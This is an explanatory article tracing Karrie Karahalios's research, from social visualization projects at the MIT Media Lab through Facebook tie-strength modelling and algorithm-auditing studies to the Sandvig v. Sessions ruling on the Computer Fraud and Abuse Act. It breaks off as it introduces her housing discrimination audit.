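# Karrie Karahalios: her career from the MIT Media Lab to algorithm auditing at Illinois, and back to MIT

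## Who is Karrie Karahalios, and what did she work on before algorithms?

Karrie (Kyratso) Karahalios is a computer scientist who studies how people communicate through computers and how algorithms that users cannot see shape what reaches them. Since September 2025 she has been Professor of Media Arts and Sciences at the Media Lab, an interdisciplinary laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

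Karahalios earned all four of her degrees at MIT. According to MIT News' *School of Architecture and Planning welcomes new faculty*, she received a bachelor's degree in 1994, a master of engineering in 1995, a master of science in 1997 and a doctorate in 2004. The first two were in electrical engineering and computer science, and the last two, according to the MIT Media Lab, were in media arts and sciences. She joined the computer science department at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign as an assistant professor in 2004, received tenure in 2010 and, according to her University of Illinois faculty page, *Karrie Karahalios*, became a full professor in 2017.

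Karahalios began studying hidden algorithms fairly late in her career. For about a decade before that, she asked what a computer could show people about their interactions with one another, and whether seeing it would change how they behaved.

### Pictures of conversation

Her doctoral adviser was Judith Donath, who led the Media Lab's Sociable Media Group. Viegas, a fellow student, named Karahalios as the group's first PhD student in the acknowledgements of her own thesis. Online conversation at the time was almost all text. In *Visualizing conversation*, Donath, Karahalios and Viegas (1999) complained that people could search an archive of messages but got little sense of when activity surged, when newcomers arrived or how the topics changed. They responded with social visualization, the use of pictures made from records of conversation or contact and meant to show people the patterns in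 their own interaction.

Karahalios began Loom, one of her early projects, in a class. It drew the traffic of a newsgroup on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups older than the web. MIT Media Lab's *Loom* describes a canvas where each row stands for one user and time runs from left to right. Lines join messages in the same thread, and colours mark different subjects. A viewer first sees the whole period, with bright patches where traffic is heavy. The viewer then sorts the busiest posters to the top, zooms in, and at the lowest level opens the text of a single message.

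Karahalios compared two groups this way. In a group for Java programmers, most threads were short, with a question and then an answer. In soc.culture.greek, threads passed quickly among many users and the weave was much denser, though one person posted many messages that never became part of a thread. A second view coloured replies red and opening posts white, which separated people who mostly answered from people who mostly started threads. She had also coloured messages by tone. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman remarked in *Karrie Karahalios*, his notes on a talk she gave at Harvard's Berkman Center, that the result showed a very irate group.

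These are a designer's own readings of her pictures, and they don't establish that newsgroup members would see the same things or act on them. Donath raised a related difficulty in *A Semantic Approach to Visualizing Online Conversations*, where she argued that no depiction of social data is neutral, because the designer's values and prejudices affect both the categories and the images chosen for them. Even a plain text window, in her view, has a mood of businesslike monotony. She thought it better to design with this in mind than to pretend otherwise.

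### Linking two public spaces

While Loom draws conversations that people are already having, Karahalios's doctoral thesis is about linking physical spaces and prompting unplanned conversations between the people in them. Visualization is one of the methods it uses.

Organisations had begun to install large video walls in lobbies and kitchens so that staff at different sites could meet by chance. In *Social catalysts*, Karahalios (2004) listed several reasons why the results had been disappointing. People lacked privacy in front of the camera. They could not tell where the person on the screen was looking, because a camera set away from the display makes people seem to look elsewhere. The two rooms did not fit together as one space, and employees worried about appearing too social at work. Most such links were designed to imitate a face-to-face meeting and seemed worse by comparison. Karahalios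 proposed designing instead for kinds of interaction that only a linked space allows.

Her central idea was the social catalyst, a feature built into a shared space to prompt people to interact. She took it from the sociologist William Whyte, who in 1969 began a sixteen-year study of public spaces in New York and other cities. Whyte noticed that a street performer or a sculpture gives strangers a reason to speak to each other, and called the effect triangulation. Karahalios renamed it because triangulation already had other meanings in computer graphics and ethnography.

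Telemurals, which she built with Donath, linked two MIT graduate dormitories through images projected on their walls. Each site had a camera, a microphone and a projector. The system combined silhouettes of the people at both sites into one image, showing local people in orange, remote people in red, and any overlap in yellow. A speech recogniser displayed what people said as text on the wall, and its frequent mistakes were part of the humour. The silhouettes filled in with detail as people talked and moved more, and faded back when conversation stopped, so participants controlled how much of themselves they revealed by how much they took part.

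Karahalios and Donath observed the link in May and June 2003, revising the design as they went. They sat in the halls with a notebook and watched video from a wall camera and recordings of the abstracted image. Plain video had attracted nobody, and some residents avoided it. A cartoon-like rendering drew more people. Silhouettes gave people a safe way to begin, but exchanges rarely got past "Hello" and "Where are you?", and gradually adding detail lengthened discussions only slightly. People used the link more per hour when it ran for two hours at a time than when it was on all day, perhaps because it then became an event. One of the more than 1,200 residents complained, about the microphones rather than the images.

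For the first three weeks, hardly anyone spoke across the link. Some residents mistook the wall for an odd mirror, and others telephoned each other to check that the connection was real. Speech rose fivefold after the researchers put up signs labelling the microphone and the speaker. In *Seeing More*, Bergstrom and Karahalios (2007) later credited Telemurals with raising conversation to at least five times its normal level, but the original observation compares the wall before and after the signs, not a hall with and without Telemurals. The signs may well have let the catalysts work, since people who knew about the microphone stayed to see whether the recogniser would get their words right. But the hours, the rendering and one of the sites all changed within a few months, and many residents of the newer dormitory had lived in the other. The study is good evidence about how people took to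 an unfamiliar medium, but it can't isolate the effect of any one catalyst.

### The Social Spaces Group

At Illinois, Karahalios set up the Social Spaces Group. According to a 2009 biography from the eComm conference, *Karrie Karahalios*, the group aimed to let users perceive conversational patterns "that are present, but not obvious" in ordinary interfaces. It extended the Loom idea from text to speech, and from archived conversations to live ones.

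The Conversation Clock, built with Tony Bergstrom, was a table for up to four people, each wearing a lapel microphone with its own colour. The system sampled the sound and projected a mark for each sample onto the tabletop. Louder speech produced longer marks, silence produced dots, and marks overlapped when people spoke at once. The marks ran clockwise to form a ring, and older rings moved towards the centre, like those in a tree trunk. An earlier display by DiMicco and colleagues had labelled people as "over-participating" or "under-participating". Bergstrom and Karahalios chose not to label people. Software can detect that two people are speaking at once, but whether the second is interrupting or agreeing depends on context that only the people at the table have. In *Social mirrors as social signals*, Karahalios and Bergstrom called a display like the Clock a social mirror.

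They tested it on groups who already knew each other and had their own reason to meet. Each group met three times, with the projection on only in the second session, when they tried showing five minutes and twenty minutes of history. People looked away from the conversation and at the table more often. Those who had talked more than average in the first session took shorter turns, and those who had talked less took more turns. Between the first and second halves of the projected session, the measure of time spent leading the conversation fell from 20.2 to 16.9 among the heavier talkers and rose from 6.9 to 11.2 among the quieter ones.

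That is a real narrowing, but the numbers are small (15 people and 8 in the last comparison). Because people were sorted by a single baseline session, some drift back towards the average would be likely even without the Clock. The comparison between the two halves of the second session is less affected by this, so it is more persuasive. Participants rated their satisfaction at about 3 out of 5 and found the Clock somewhat distracting and somewhat helpful.

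The group's work with autistic children had a more ambitious goal. It used the same kind of picture to encourage a child to vocalize, while the Clock had only tried to balance several voices. Hailpern, Karahalios and colleagues (2008), in *Creating a Spoken Impact*, worked with five children aged three to eight who could not communicate by speaking, signing or typing. Specialists in special education and in speech and hearing co-wrote the paper. The software responded to any sound the child made with shapes that fell, spun, flashed or changed size, with an echo or altered version of the child's voice, or with a burst of music afterwards.

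Because the children responded little to instructions, the researchers compared each child only with their own baseline. After some orientation visits, every child attended six sessions of roughly eight two-minute trials. The first trial in each session had no feedback and served as the baseline. The researchers measured the rate of spontaneous speech-like vocalizations, meaning sounds that could be written down phonetically and that the child was not copying from someone else. Coders annotated 1,200 minutes of video, spending more than forty minutes on each minute. Two coders agreed on 85% of occurrences.

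Hailpern and colleagues concluded that the project demonstrated the potential of computer-generated sound and images to shape the vocalizations of such children. That claim is suitably modest, since the study had only five children. The silent trial always came first, so a child who simply warmed up during a session would seem to respond to the feedback, and the researchers acknowledged that they had no control for this. A rise in speech-like sounds is also not the same as learning to speak. *Talking points*, a follow-up by Hailpern, Karahalios and colleagues, examined how feedback affected speech-like and other sounds differently, a distinction that earlier work had rarely addressed.

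### Rural and urban users of MySpace

Karahalios turned from designing spaces to measuring how people used those built by companies, working with her doctoral student Eric Gilbert. Their first large study, *The Network in the Garden* (2008), compared rural and urban Americans on MySpace, then a popular social network site. Its third author, Christian Sandvig, later became one of her main collaborators on algorithms.

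The history of the telephone gave reason to expect a difference. Karahalios pointed out in her Berkman talk that before 1920, rural America had more telephones than urban America and used them differently, with farmers listening in on shared lines for news and entertainment. A design that suits a city may therefore work badly in the countryside. According to Zuckerman, the researchers sampled about 3,000 users, split roughly equally between rural and urban, although only 24% of the population lived in rural areas. They defined a rural town as one with fewer than 2,500 people and no connection to a metropolitan area. They then examined profiles and the messages users sent one another.

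They tested five hypotheses about the rural group. It would:

- have fewer friends and comments;
- include more women;
- keep more profiles private;
- have friends who lived closer by;
- prefer strong ties to weak ones.

The data strongly supported the first four. Rural users also logged on more often, so their smaller networks did not reflect a lack of interest in the site. The researchers found that women in particular guarded their privacy, and the rural group had more women, so gender may explain some of the apparent difference in privacy between rural and urban users.

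According to Zuckerman, the researchers could neither prove nor disprove the fifth hypothesis, because it was unclear how to tell a strong tie from a weak one. MySpace recorded whether two people were friends, but not how close they were. Finding out whether rural people favour strong ties online first required a way to measure tie strength from the data a site keeps, and Gilbert and Karahalios worked on this problem next.

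### Predicting tie strength on Facebook

Tie strength is how close a relationship is. The sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced the concept in 1973 as a probably linear combination of time, emotional intensity, intimacy and reciprocal services. Weak ties are useful because acquaintances often bring news that close friends don't have. Later researchers added network structure, emotional support and social distance, such as differences in education or politics. In *Predicting Tie Strength With Social Media* (2009), Gilbert and Karahalios asked whether Facebook data could stand in for these seven dimensions.

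Gilbert and Karahalios brought 35 people into the laboratory, mostly students and staff at Illinois, 23 of them women. A browser script took each participant through a random selection of their Facebook friends and inserted five questions into every profile. Two asked how strong the relationship was and how the participant would feel about asking the friend for a loan of $100 or more. The others concerned help in finding a job, being unfriended, and whether the participant would bring the friend along to another site. Participants answered by moving a slider, and in half an hour they rated 62 friends each on average, or 2,184 friendships in all, while the script collected data from the pages they opened. The researchers worked this way partly to protect privacy and partly to comply with Facebook's terms of service.

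They identified 74 possible predictors. Measures of intensity included the number of words two people had exchanged on their Walls (the public message boards on their profiles). Measures of intimacy included days since the last communication, joint appearances in photographs, and words from categories such as family, home and health. They measured duration only by days since the first communication. They used mutual friends and shared groups to measure structure, and the difference in academic degrees as one measure of social distance.

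The model is mostly linear. For friend *i*,

*s*ᵢ = α + β*R*ᵢ + γ*D*ᵢ + *N*(*i*) + εᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is the strength of the tie, *R*ᵢ holds 67 individual variables, *D*ᵢ holds interactions between pairs of variables from different or the same dimensions, and εᵢ is the error. The term *N*(*i*) describes the participant's ties to the friends that he or she shares with *i*, using their mean, median, spread, extremes and so on. The thought behind it is that someone who knows your mother and brother is probably not just a business contact. But this makes the model circular, since each tie strength now depends on others that are also unknown. Gilbert and Karahalios dealt with that by setting every strength to zero, fitting the regression, feeding the estimates back into *N*(*i*) and fitting again. The values settled after nine rounds.

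On the general question about strength, the model explained a little over half of the variation in ratings (adjusted *R*² of 0.534), with an average error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they split friends into strong and weak at the mean, the model classified 87.2% correctly. Intimacy had the most weight, 32.8% of the total. Structure had little effect by itself but changed the effect of other dimensions, so a friend's clique influenced the estimate for that friend.

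Some of the coefficients are easy to misread. Days since first communication had one of the largest. Gilbert and Karahalios explained that they had to assign extreme values to the many pairs who had never communicated on Facebook, and that the big difference was between no contact and a single message. Zuckerman took the coefficient to mean that people add their most important contacts first. Longer private threads went with *weaker* ties, perhaps because close friends need fewer words.

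The ten interviews about the worst predictions are arguably as informative as the accuracy figure. One participant rated a friend 0.96 where the model predicted 0.47, because the two kept in touch by telephone, email and instant messages. Another rated a former partner 0.6 because she hoped they would be friends again, though they had hardly spoken in six years; the model predicted 0.11. A third talked to her neighbour through the Facebook account of the neighbour's three-year-old son. Gilbert and Karahalios doubted that a system ever could, or should, detect some of these circumstances.

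The 87.2% figure comes from testing the model on the same friendships the researchers had used to fit it. They considered a test on held-back data unnecessary because the model was highly constrained and they had not tuned the dividing line. That reasoning addresses concerns about the line better than it addresses the risk of fitting well over a hundred coefficients to the friends of 35 people at one university. In *Predicting Tie Strength with the Facebook API*, Spiliotopoulos, Pereira and Oakley later ran a similar study with 90 participants and 1,728 friendships. They separated strong from weak ties only 65.9% of the time, though they reached 86.3% when separating very strong ties from the rest. Their study is not a replication, because they had just 18 variables, collected through Facebook's programming interface, but it suggests that the 2009 figure depends a good deal on how much data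 researchers can get.

Gilbert and Karahalios wanted software to use such estimates. A site could predict which friends should see private photographs, or order Facebook's Newsfeed by closeness, perhaps with settings users could adjust. They tried the idea on Twitter with We Meddle, which sorted the people a user followed into inner and outer circles and showed the inner circle's messages in a larger size. Zuckerman tried it and liked some of the groupings, but found the inner circle hard to judge because many of the people closest to him weren't on Twitter. We Meddle estimated more than 200,000 relationships for people in 52 countries. In *Predicting Tie Strength in a New Medium*, Gilbert found that the Facebook model largely carried over to Twitter.

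Gilbert had left Illinois by then. He completed his doctorate under Karahalios in 2011 with a thesis called *Computing Tie Strength*, joined Georgia Tech as an assistant professor the same year, and moved to the University of Michigan's School of Information in 2018.

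## How did she and her collaborators begin to study hidden algorithms?

In 2009, Gilbert and Karahalios suggested that Facebook might order its Newsfeed by how close users were to each other. Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, using rules it did not publish. By 2013, Karahalios was studying what users knew about this kind of filtering and how outsiders could find out what it did.

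Her main collaborators came from different fields. Christian Sandvig, a co-author of the 2008 MySpace study, is a communication scholar who studies new communication infrastructures and their consequences for public policy. He was at the University of Michigan in 2014 and still there in 2025. Kevin Hamilton is an artist and historian of digital media. Cedric Langbort is a game theorist who applies control theory to large public infrastructures. Both worked at Illinois when the group wrote its first papers on algorithms. Motahhare Eslami, a computer scientist then at Illinois, was first author of the group's studies of Facebook users and had moved to Carnegie Mellon University by 2021.

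Several of them met through the Center for People and Infrastructures. Karahalios founded the center in 2011 and co-directed it, according to her University of Illinois faculty page. Langbort was the other co-director in 2014. The group thought of algorithms as part of infrastructure because software increasingly ran systems such as traffic control and news sorting. The center later became the Center for Just Infrastructures, described in her profile at Illinois's Coordinated Science Laboratory as "dedicated to the interrogation of people, algorithms, and their everyday infrastructures".

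### Borrowing a method from housing tests

*Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 conference paper that Karahalios wrote with Sandvig, Hamilton and Langbort, opens with SABRE, American Airlines' computer reservation system. The airline launched it in 1960, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States were using it to book flights on most carriers. Employees at American noticed that people tended to pick the first flight on the list even when it wasn't the best match, so they chose sorting criteria that favoured American's own flights. They called this "screen science". Agents and rival airlines saw that the top result was often one of American's flights that was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives.

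Antitrust investigations followed. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display of American's flights was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board required reservation systems to disclose their criteria for ranking flights, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

Travel agents could spot bias in SABRE because they knew the other flights. Sandvig and colleagues thought that bias in later systems would be harder to detect. They cited Benjamin Edelman's finding that Google put its own Google Health first in results for health-related keywords. Users might have been just as happy with that page as with another reputable one, so they had no reason to complain, even though the practice harmed Google's competitors. Personalization makes detection harder still, because one person's results show little about what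 everyone else gets. The researchers concluded that finding such patterns takes systematic tests.

Social scientists already had a method for this, the audit study, in which researchers send matched people or applications through a real process and vary one characteristic. For example, two testers with similar finances, one Black and one white, ask about the same apartment, or employers receive equivalent résumés from "Emily" and "Lakisha". Sandvig and colleagues credited the method to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, traced it further back, to civic groups that worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s.

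Audit studies break some ordinary rules of research ethics. The landlords and employers being tested don't consent, and even those who don't discriminate lose time on fake applicants. Researchers have generally accepted this because the evidence matters so much. Sandvig and colleagues wanted the same allowance for an algorithm audit, a test of an automated system that compares what it gives to different users or inputs, usually to find discrimination. But they saw a big difference between a housing study, which estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, none of whom matters much individually, and an audit of web search in a country where Google has nearly the whole market, which is an investigation of Google. They therefore expected resistance from companies, "particularly so from the guilty".

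### Five ways to audit an algorithm

Sandvig and colleagues described five audit designs. In a *code audit*, researchers obtain the algorithm itself, as the 1984 rule allowed for SABRE. Companies usually treat their code as a trade secret, and publishing it can help spammers. Even Reddit, which made most of its code public, withheld a part that protects its voting system. More fundamentally, reading the code may not reveal what it does. No programmer writes an explicit instruction to discriminate by race, and the harm may appear only when the program runs on particular data. Expert programmers disagreed publicly about what the open part of Reddit's ranking code did.

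A *noninvasive user audit* collects information from ordinary users, through surveys or by asking them to share their searches and results. It carries little legal risk because it doesn't interfere with the platform. But users aren't randomly assigned to different conditions, so causes are hard to establish, and researchers will miss discrimination against poor or minority users if the sample includes too few of them. People also remember badly and may not want to discuss their health, race or income. Collecting data automatically through a browser add-on removes some of the error.

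In a *scraping audit*, a program sends repeated requests to a site and records the answers. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this approach to count 76,897 micro-genres on Netflix. The method suits public information, but it again lacks random assignment. The main obstacle was legal, because a site's terms of service, the rules it sets for users, often forbid automatic downloading. The researchers feared that breaking these rules could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law that makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. One of the four had received legal advice that such scraping was almost certainly illegal. Karahalios later went to court over this threat.

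The *sock puppet audit* most closely resembles the housing tests. Researchers replace the human testers with artificial users controlled by a program, so they can vary one trait at a time, including sensitive ones such as HIV status or poverty. This gives the best evidence about cause, but it requires false accounts and false data, which bring the same legal risk and let the company claim harm. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that the design would work in many important cases, although Karahalios's later housing audit used it.

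They preferred the *crowdsourced or collaborative audit*, in which paid workers or volunteers do the testing. Someone could pay people around the world to run the same search and save the results, with no deception. The law appeared to allow people to carry out such repetitive tests, though it might punish the use of a program that imitated a person, and the researchers found this distinction absurd. The drawbacks were cost and, when testers pretended to be someone else, the same false data.

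The paper proposed audit designs that the group hadn't yet compared in practice. Researchers risked prosecution for computer audits that put almost no burden on a platform, although those in the 1970s had been free to take up the time of honest landlords. Sandvig and colleagues therefore called for exceptions to the CFAA for audits in the public interest, and for an "algorithm observatory" that would test platforms routinely. The Ada Lovelace Institute has since reviewed academic audit methods for regulators who have to inspect platforms.

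### What Facebook users did not know

The group's best-known early study examined the people using an algorithm, Facebook's feed filter. Karahalios and her colleagues had asked people about it informally, and almost nobody knew that Facebook filtered the feed. A professor of medicine wondered why in the world the company would do that. According to Social Science Space, graduate students in a pilot hadn't known about the filtering either, and the full study ran from April to November 2013.

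Eslami, Rickman and colleagues reported the results in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (2015). They recruited 40 people around Champaign, Illinois, with quotas for gender, age, race and socioeconomic status that matched the US population. Twenty-one were students, faculty or staff at the university. The researchers first tested algorithm awareness, or whether users know that an algorithm selects or orders what they see. One question was whether a public post by an imaginary friend, Sarah, would appear in the participant's feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left anything out. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

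Each participant then logged into FeedVis, a tool the group had built. It collected up to a week of posts from all of a person's friends and showed them in one column, with the posts Facebook had shown in another. Hidden posts had a white background. Another view sorted friends by the share of their posts that Facebook had shown, from "rarely shown" to "mostly shown". Participants could then move friends and posts between categories to make the feed they wanted.

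Fifteen of the unaware participants were very surprised by the length of the full column, and one compared it to waking up in *The Matrix*. Some had drawn conclusions about their friendships from the feed. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted, and one thought a friend with family troubles had closed her account. The paper's title comes from a woman who took a friend's absence to mean that they weren't close. Nineteen participants, including some who already knew about the filtering, were dissatisfied or angry.

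Much of this faded as they looked at what Facebook had hidden, which included many birthday wishes and other exchanges between friends that didn't involve them. Twenty-one participants came to appreciate the filter. On average, they moved only 17% of the posts they were asked to sort, but 43% of their friends. They objected more to which people Facebook had hidden than to which posts, and were especially unhappy about missing family.

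Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-one had begun to manipulate their feeds, for example by switching to the most recent posts or by "liking" more carefully. Eslami and colleagues reported that 83% had changed their behaviour, but they also counted nine people who reported no change, which would make the share 70%. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. The participant quoted in the paper's title had stopped using Facebook.

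The researchers wrote that knowing about the algorithm made people more satisfied over time. Their figures don't quite support this, because the researchers counted people whose satisfaction rose together with people whose satisfaction didn't change. Ten participants never replied, and there was no control group. The finding that people had misread their friendships is better supported, because it requires only that some users made the mistake.

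The 62.5% figure needs more caution. Even a random sample of 40 would leave a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and this was a quota sample from one area. Eslami and colleagues acknowledged that their sample lacked geographic diversity and that they studied only one algorithm. Their comparison of aware and unaware users has similar limits. Aware participants opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, against 7 for the others, and all seven participants who managed a page or group were aware. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference, but a difference could easily go undetected in groups of 15 and 25. It is also unclear whether people learned about the filter by adjusting their feeds or adjusted their feeds because they knew about it.

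### Ten folk theories

Participants had also explained the filtering aloud as they explored FeedVis. In *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) found ten folk theories in these interviews, which are users' own informal explanations of how a system works.

Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* listed all ten theories. People thought that interacting with a friend brought more of that friend's posts (the Personal Engagement Theory), or that hiding things and changing settings shaped the feed (the Control Panel Theory). Some participants believed that popular posts spread further, that plain text reached more people than photos or video, or that original photos did better than shared ones. Other explanations were based on the friend, including shared group membership, a recent friendship and how often the friend posted. One participant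 thought the selection might be random. Under the "Eye of Providence" theory, Facebook was all-seeing and beyond understanding.

A folk theory can be useful even when it is wrong. The researchers cited a 1986 study of home heating by Willett Kempton, who found that people who wrongly thought a thermostat worked like a tap sometimes used less energy than people with a more accurate theory. Facebook users got less practical help from their theories. When asked how they would change what appeared in the feed, participants relied only on the Personal Engagement and Control Panel theories, and eight of the 40 could think of no way to do it.

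French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, studied folk theories on a much larger scale. They collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from 3,375 people, then grouped them into folk theories in two further studies of more than 1,500 people each. Because they asked how people picture a feed, their results extend the work on folk theories but do not measure how many users are unaware of filtering.

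### Settings that do nothing

In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues, including Karahalios, Sandvig, Hamilton and Eslami, tested whether people can tell if the settings they rely on to control a feed work. In an interview study and an online study, they gave people a Twitter feed with a slider for the popularity of posts. The slider worked for some people and shuffled the feed at random for others.

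People were more satisfied when they had a control, whether it worked or not. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves. On real social media, the researchers found that the existing settings had little effect on satisfaction and that users often improvised, for example by scrolling quickly.

Seven years later, some of the same researchers tested for the effect again and found it much weaker. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) used a national panel recruited from random US addresses. The researchers analysed 762 people after excluding many others, often for careless answers. Each person browsed a feed for a minute with no setting, a working slider, a fake slider, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. Hsu and colleagues estimated that providing a setting raised satisfaction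 by 0.13, whereas the 2018 study had found that a fake slider raised it by about one point on a seven-point scale.

Part of the reason is that only about 30% of those who had a slider used it. Those who did felt slightly more in control and slightly more satisfied, even when the slider was fake. Neither the swap button nor random order by itself did much, so Hsu and colleagues thought people's expectations of the slider best explained the effect. They found a similarly small effect in follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users.

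They also raised a possible flaw in the original study. The 2018 system showed ten posts at a time, and moving the slider, whether real or fake, brought up new ones. People may have been happier because they had more to read. In the 2025 version, they could see more posts by scrolling. The later result better indicates the size of the effect, but a minute with a feed built mostly from general topics is a weak test of how people feel about settings they use for years.

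### Credit for the method

Researchers were already testing algorithms from outside before Karahalios and her colleagues published their 2014 paper, and had used at least three of the five designs. The catalogue *list of algorithm audits* includes a 2012 study by Mikians and colleagues that used sock puppets to look for price and search discrimination, and a 2013 study for which they recruited a crowd. It also includes Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of Google's advertisements. According to a course timeline from Penn HCI, a group at the University of Pennsylvania, Sweeney found that Google was 25% more likely to show advertisements suggesting an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white ones. Northeastern University also has an audit group, which shares data and code on *Auditing Algorithms @ Northeastern*.

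The 2014 paper gave these scattered tests a common framework. It connected them to the civil rights tradition, sorted them by design, and set out the legal risks of each. Researchers still use its categories. Karahalios and Sandvig returned to the subject with Danaë Metaxa and others in a long review, *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park et al., 2021).

The meaning of "audit" has since become looser. Vecchione and colleagues pointed out that in social science an audit is a field experiment that measures discrimination, while people now use the word for almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including checks of accuracy. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, sorted the harms studied in audits into discrimination, distortion, exploitation and misjudgement. The 2014 paper contributed to the looser usage by counting a user survey as an audit, with the caveat that this might be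 "stretching a point". FeedVis would not count under the strict definition, because it showed users an algorithm's choices without testing whether they were unfair to anyone.

### Who gets to do the auditing

Vecchione and colleagues objected, more seriously, that an audit can measure a harm without giving the people who suffer it any power. In the community surveys of the 1940s and 1950s, residents gathered the evidence themselves with training from researchers, and their participation was one of the aims. Later social scientists wanted tighter control and turned to fictitious résumés, which need no testers from the community. Sock puppets go further in the same direction. An audit also covers only one moment, such as the decision to call an applicant, and misses discrimination that builds up over a lifetime.

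The 2014 paper's collaborative design is a partial answer, since it would let networks of volunteers investigate systems that worried them. But researchers would probably still choose the questions. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021), which Eslami co-wrote, examined cases where users organised the work themselves. In one, guests on Booking.com noticed that its ratings did not match their own and began to investigate. In another, Twitter users posted test images after seeing that the site's automatic cropping favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter had checked the system for bias before using it.

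Shen and colleagues argued that experts miss such problems because they lack the relevant experience or don't foresee how people will use a system. One company's team spent months removing race and gender bias from image-captioning software and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

These are mostly cases where users did find something, so we can't tell from them how often such efforts fail or mislead. Vecchione and colleagues described a case with a different outcome, in which an entrepreneur complained on Twitter in 2019 that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's. Others reported the same, but New York's financial regulator investigated and cleared Apple of wrongdoing. Vecchione and colleagues suggested letting users identify likely problems and having researchers test them systematically. This would combine users' knowledge of where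 to look with the controls they lack. Neither users nor researchers can compel a company to act on the results. In response to the cropping tests, Twitter voluntarily promised to revise the system and give users more say over previews.

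## What did her housing audit find, and what did the lawsuit over such research decide?

The legal risk that worried Karahalios and her colleagues in 2014 came from a clause of the CFAA that applies when someone obtains information from a computer through unauthorized access. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), Judge John D. Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained that this "Access Provision" covers just about every computer connected to the internet, including those that run websites. A first offence carries a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum prison term rises to five years if the offender acted for financial gain, was furthering another crime or civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. Repeat offences carry up to ten years.

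The statute doesn't define authorization. If a website's terms of service can set the limits of authorization, the site's owner in effect decides what is criminal. Prosecutors had already tried this theory in *United States v. Drew*. They charged a woman who had used a false Myspace account to bully her daughter's teenage classmate, and one of the counts rested only on her breach of Myspace's terms. The jury acquitted her of the more serious charge but convicted her of a lesser one. The judge threw out that conviction because reading the law that way made it unconstitutionally vague.

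Researchers who send testers to landlords face less legal risk than those who test websites, since courts have found classic audit studies legal, according to *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) backed Karahalios's lawsuit, and the ACLU of Tennessee's *Your favorite website might be discriminating against you* stated as fact that the CFAA made illegal much of the work needed to uncover online discrimination.

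### Two research plans

In June 2016, five plaintiffs challenged the provision, although nobody had charged or threatened them. They were Karahalios, Sandvig, the Northeastern University computer scientists Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, and First Look Media Works, which published the news site *The Intercept* and wanted its journalists to be able to investigate companies' algorithms.

The four academics had two separate projects. Karahalios and Sandvig wanted to know whether real estate sites showed different homes to people of different races. They were writing a program to create bots that would each run several sock puppets. The sock puppets would search for properties while browsing in ways associated with a particular race, and the program would scrape the listings each one was shown. Many of the sites prohibited bots, and many prohibited scraping.

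Mislove and Wilson planned to study how hiring sites rank candidates. They would collect demographic data from a random selection of real profiles, then pose as employers and record the order in which the site listed job seekers. They would also invent job seekers who differed in race, gender or age and have them apply for invented jobs. To keep real applicants away, the job titles would say the job was not real, and the researchers would delete everything afterwards. Every site on their list prohibited false profiles. *Problematic Machine Behavior* recounts that an audit of Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder, which Wilson co-wrote and which was published in 2018, found that men ranked higher than women with equivalent features.

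### The 2018 ruling

The government asked Bates to dismiss the case, arguing partly that it had no interest in prosecuting harmless research. In its 2014 charging policy, it had told prosecutors that a case based solely on a breach of a website's terms "may not be warranted". The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section said in an affidavit that he did not expect such a case. Neither statement ruled out a prosecution, and Bates let the researchers sue, replying that "many things that we do not expect in fact come to pass".

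He then had to decide what the provision covered. The researchers had a case only if their own plans were arguably criminal. For much of the lawsuit, they accepted the broad reading of the law that they feared and argued that the Constitution protected them from it.

Bates read the law more narrowly than either side. In his view, the provision concerns which information a person may reach, not why they want it, how they collect it or what they do with it later. He compared exceeding authorized access to being let into a house and then entering a room that the owner has declared off limits.

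On this reading, the housing plan was legal under the CFAA. Karahalios and Sandvig would look only at pages that any visitor could see. Scraping those pages was no different in principle from using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. Using a bot to do quickly what its maker could do by hand was also legal, even if the site's terms banned bots.

But Bates concluded that creating the false accounts in the hiring plan would violate the provision, because an account gives its holder access to information that other visitors can't see.

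After interpreting the law narrowly, Bates dismissed most of the constitutional claims in March 2018. The plaintiffs had argued that the provision restricted far too much speech, was too vague, interfered with the right to petition the government and let private companies write criminal law. He kept only Mislove and Wilson's claim that punishing them for creating false accounts would violate their First Amendment right to free speech. The government had not yet offered any evidence that prosecuting people merely for giving false details would help prevent digital theft or trespass.

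Karahalios therefore had no claim left after March 2018, but a federal judge had concluded that the methods she planned to use were not a crime under the CFAA.

### The housing audit

Data collection for the published audit began that December. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) set out to create an online counterpart to the paired tests used to enforce the US Fair Housing Act. Karahalios and Sandvig were co-authors, and the first author, Joshua Asplund, was Karahalios's master's student.

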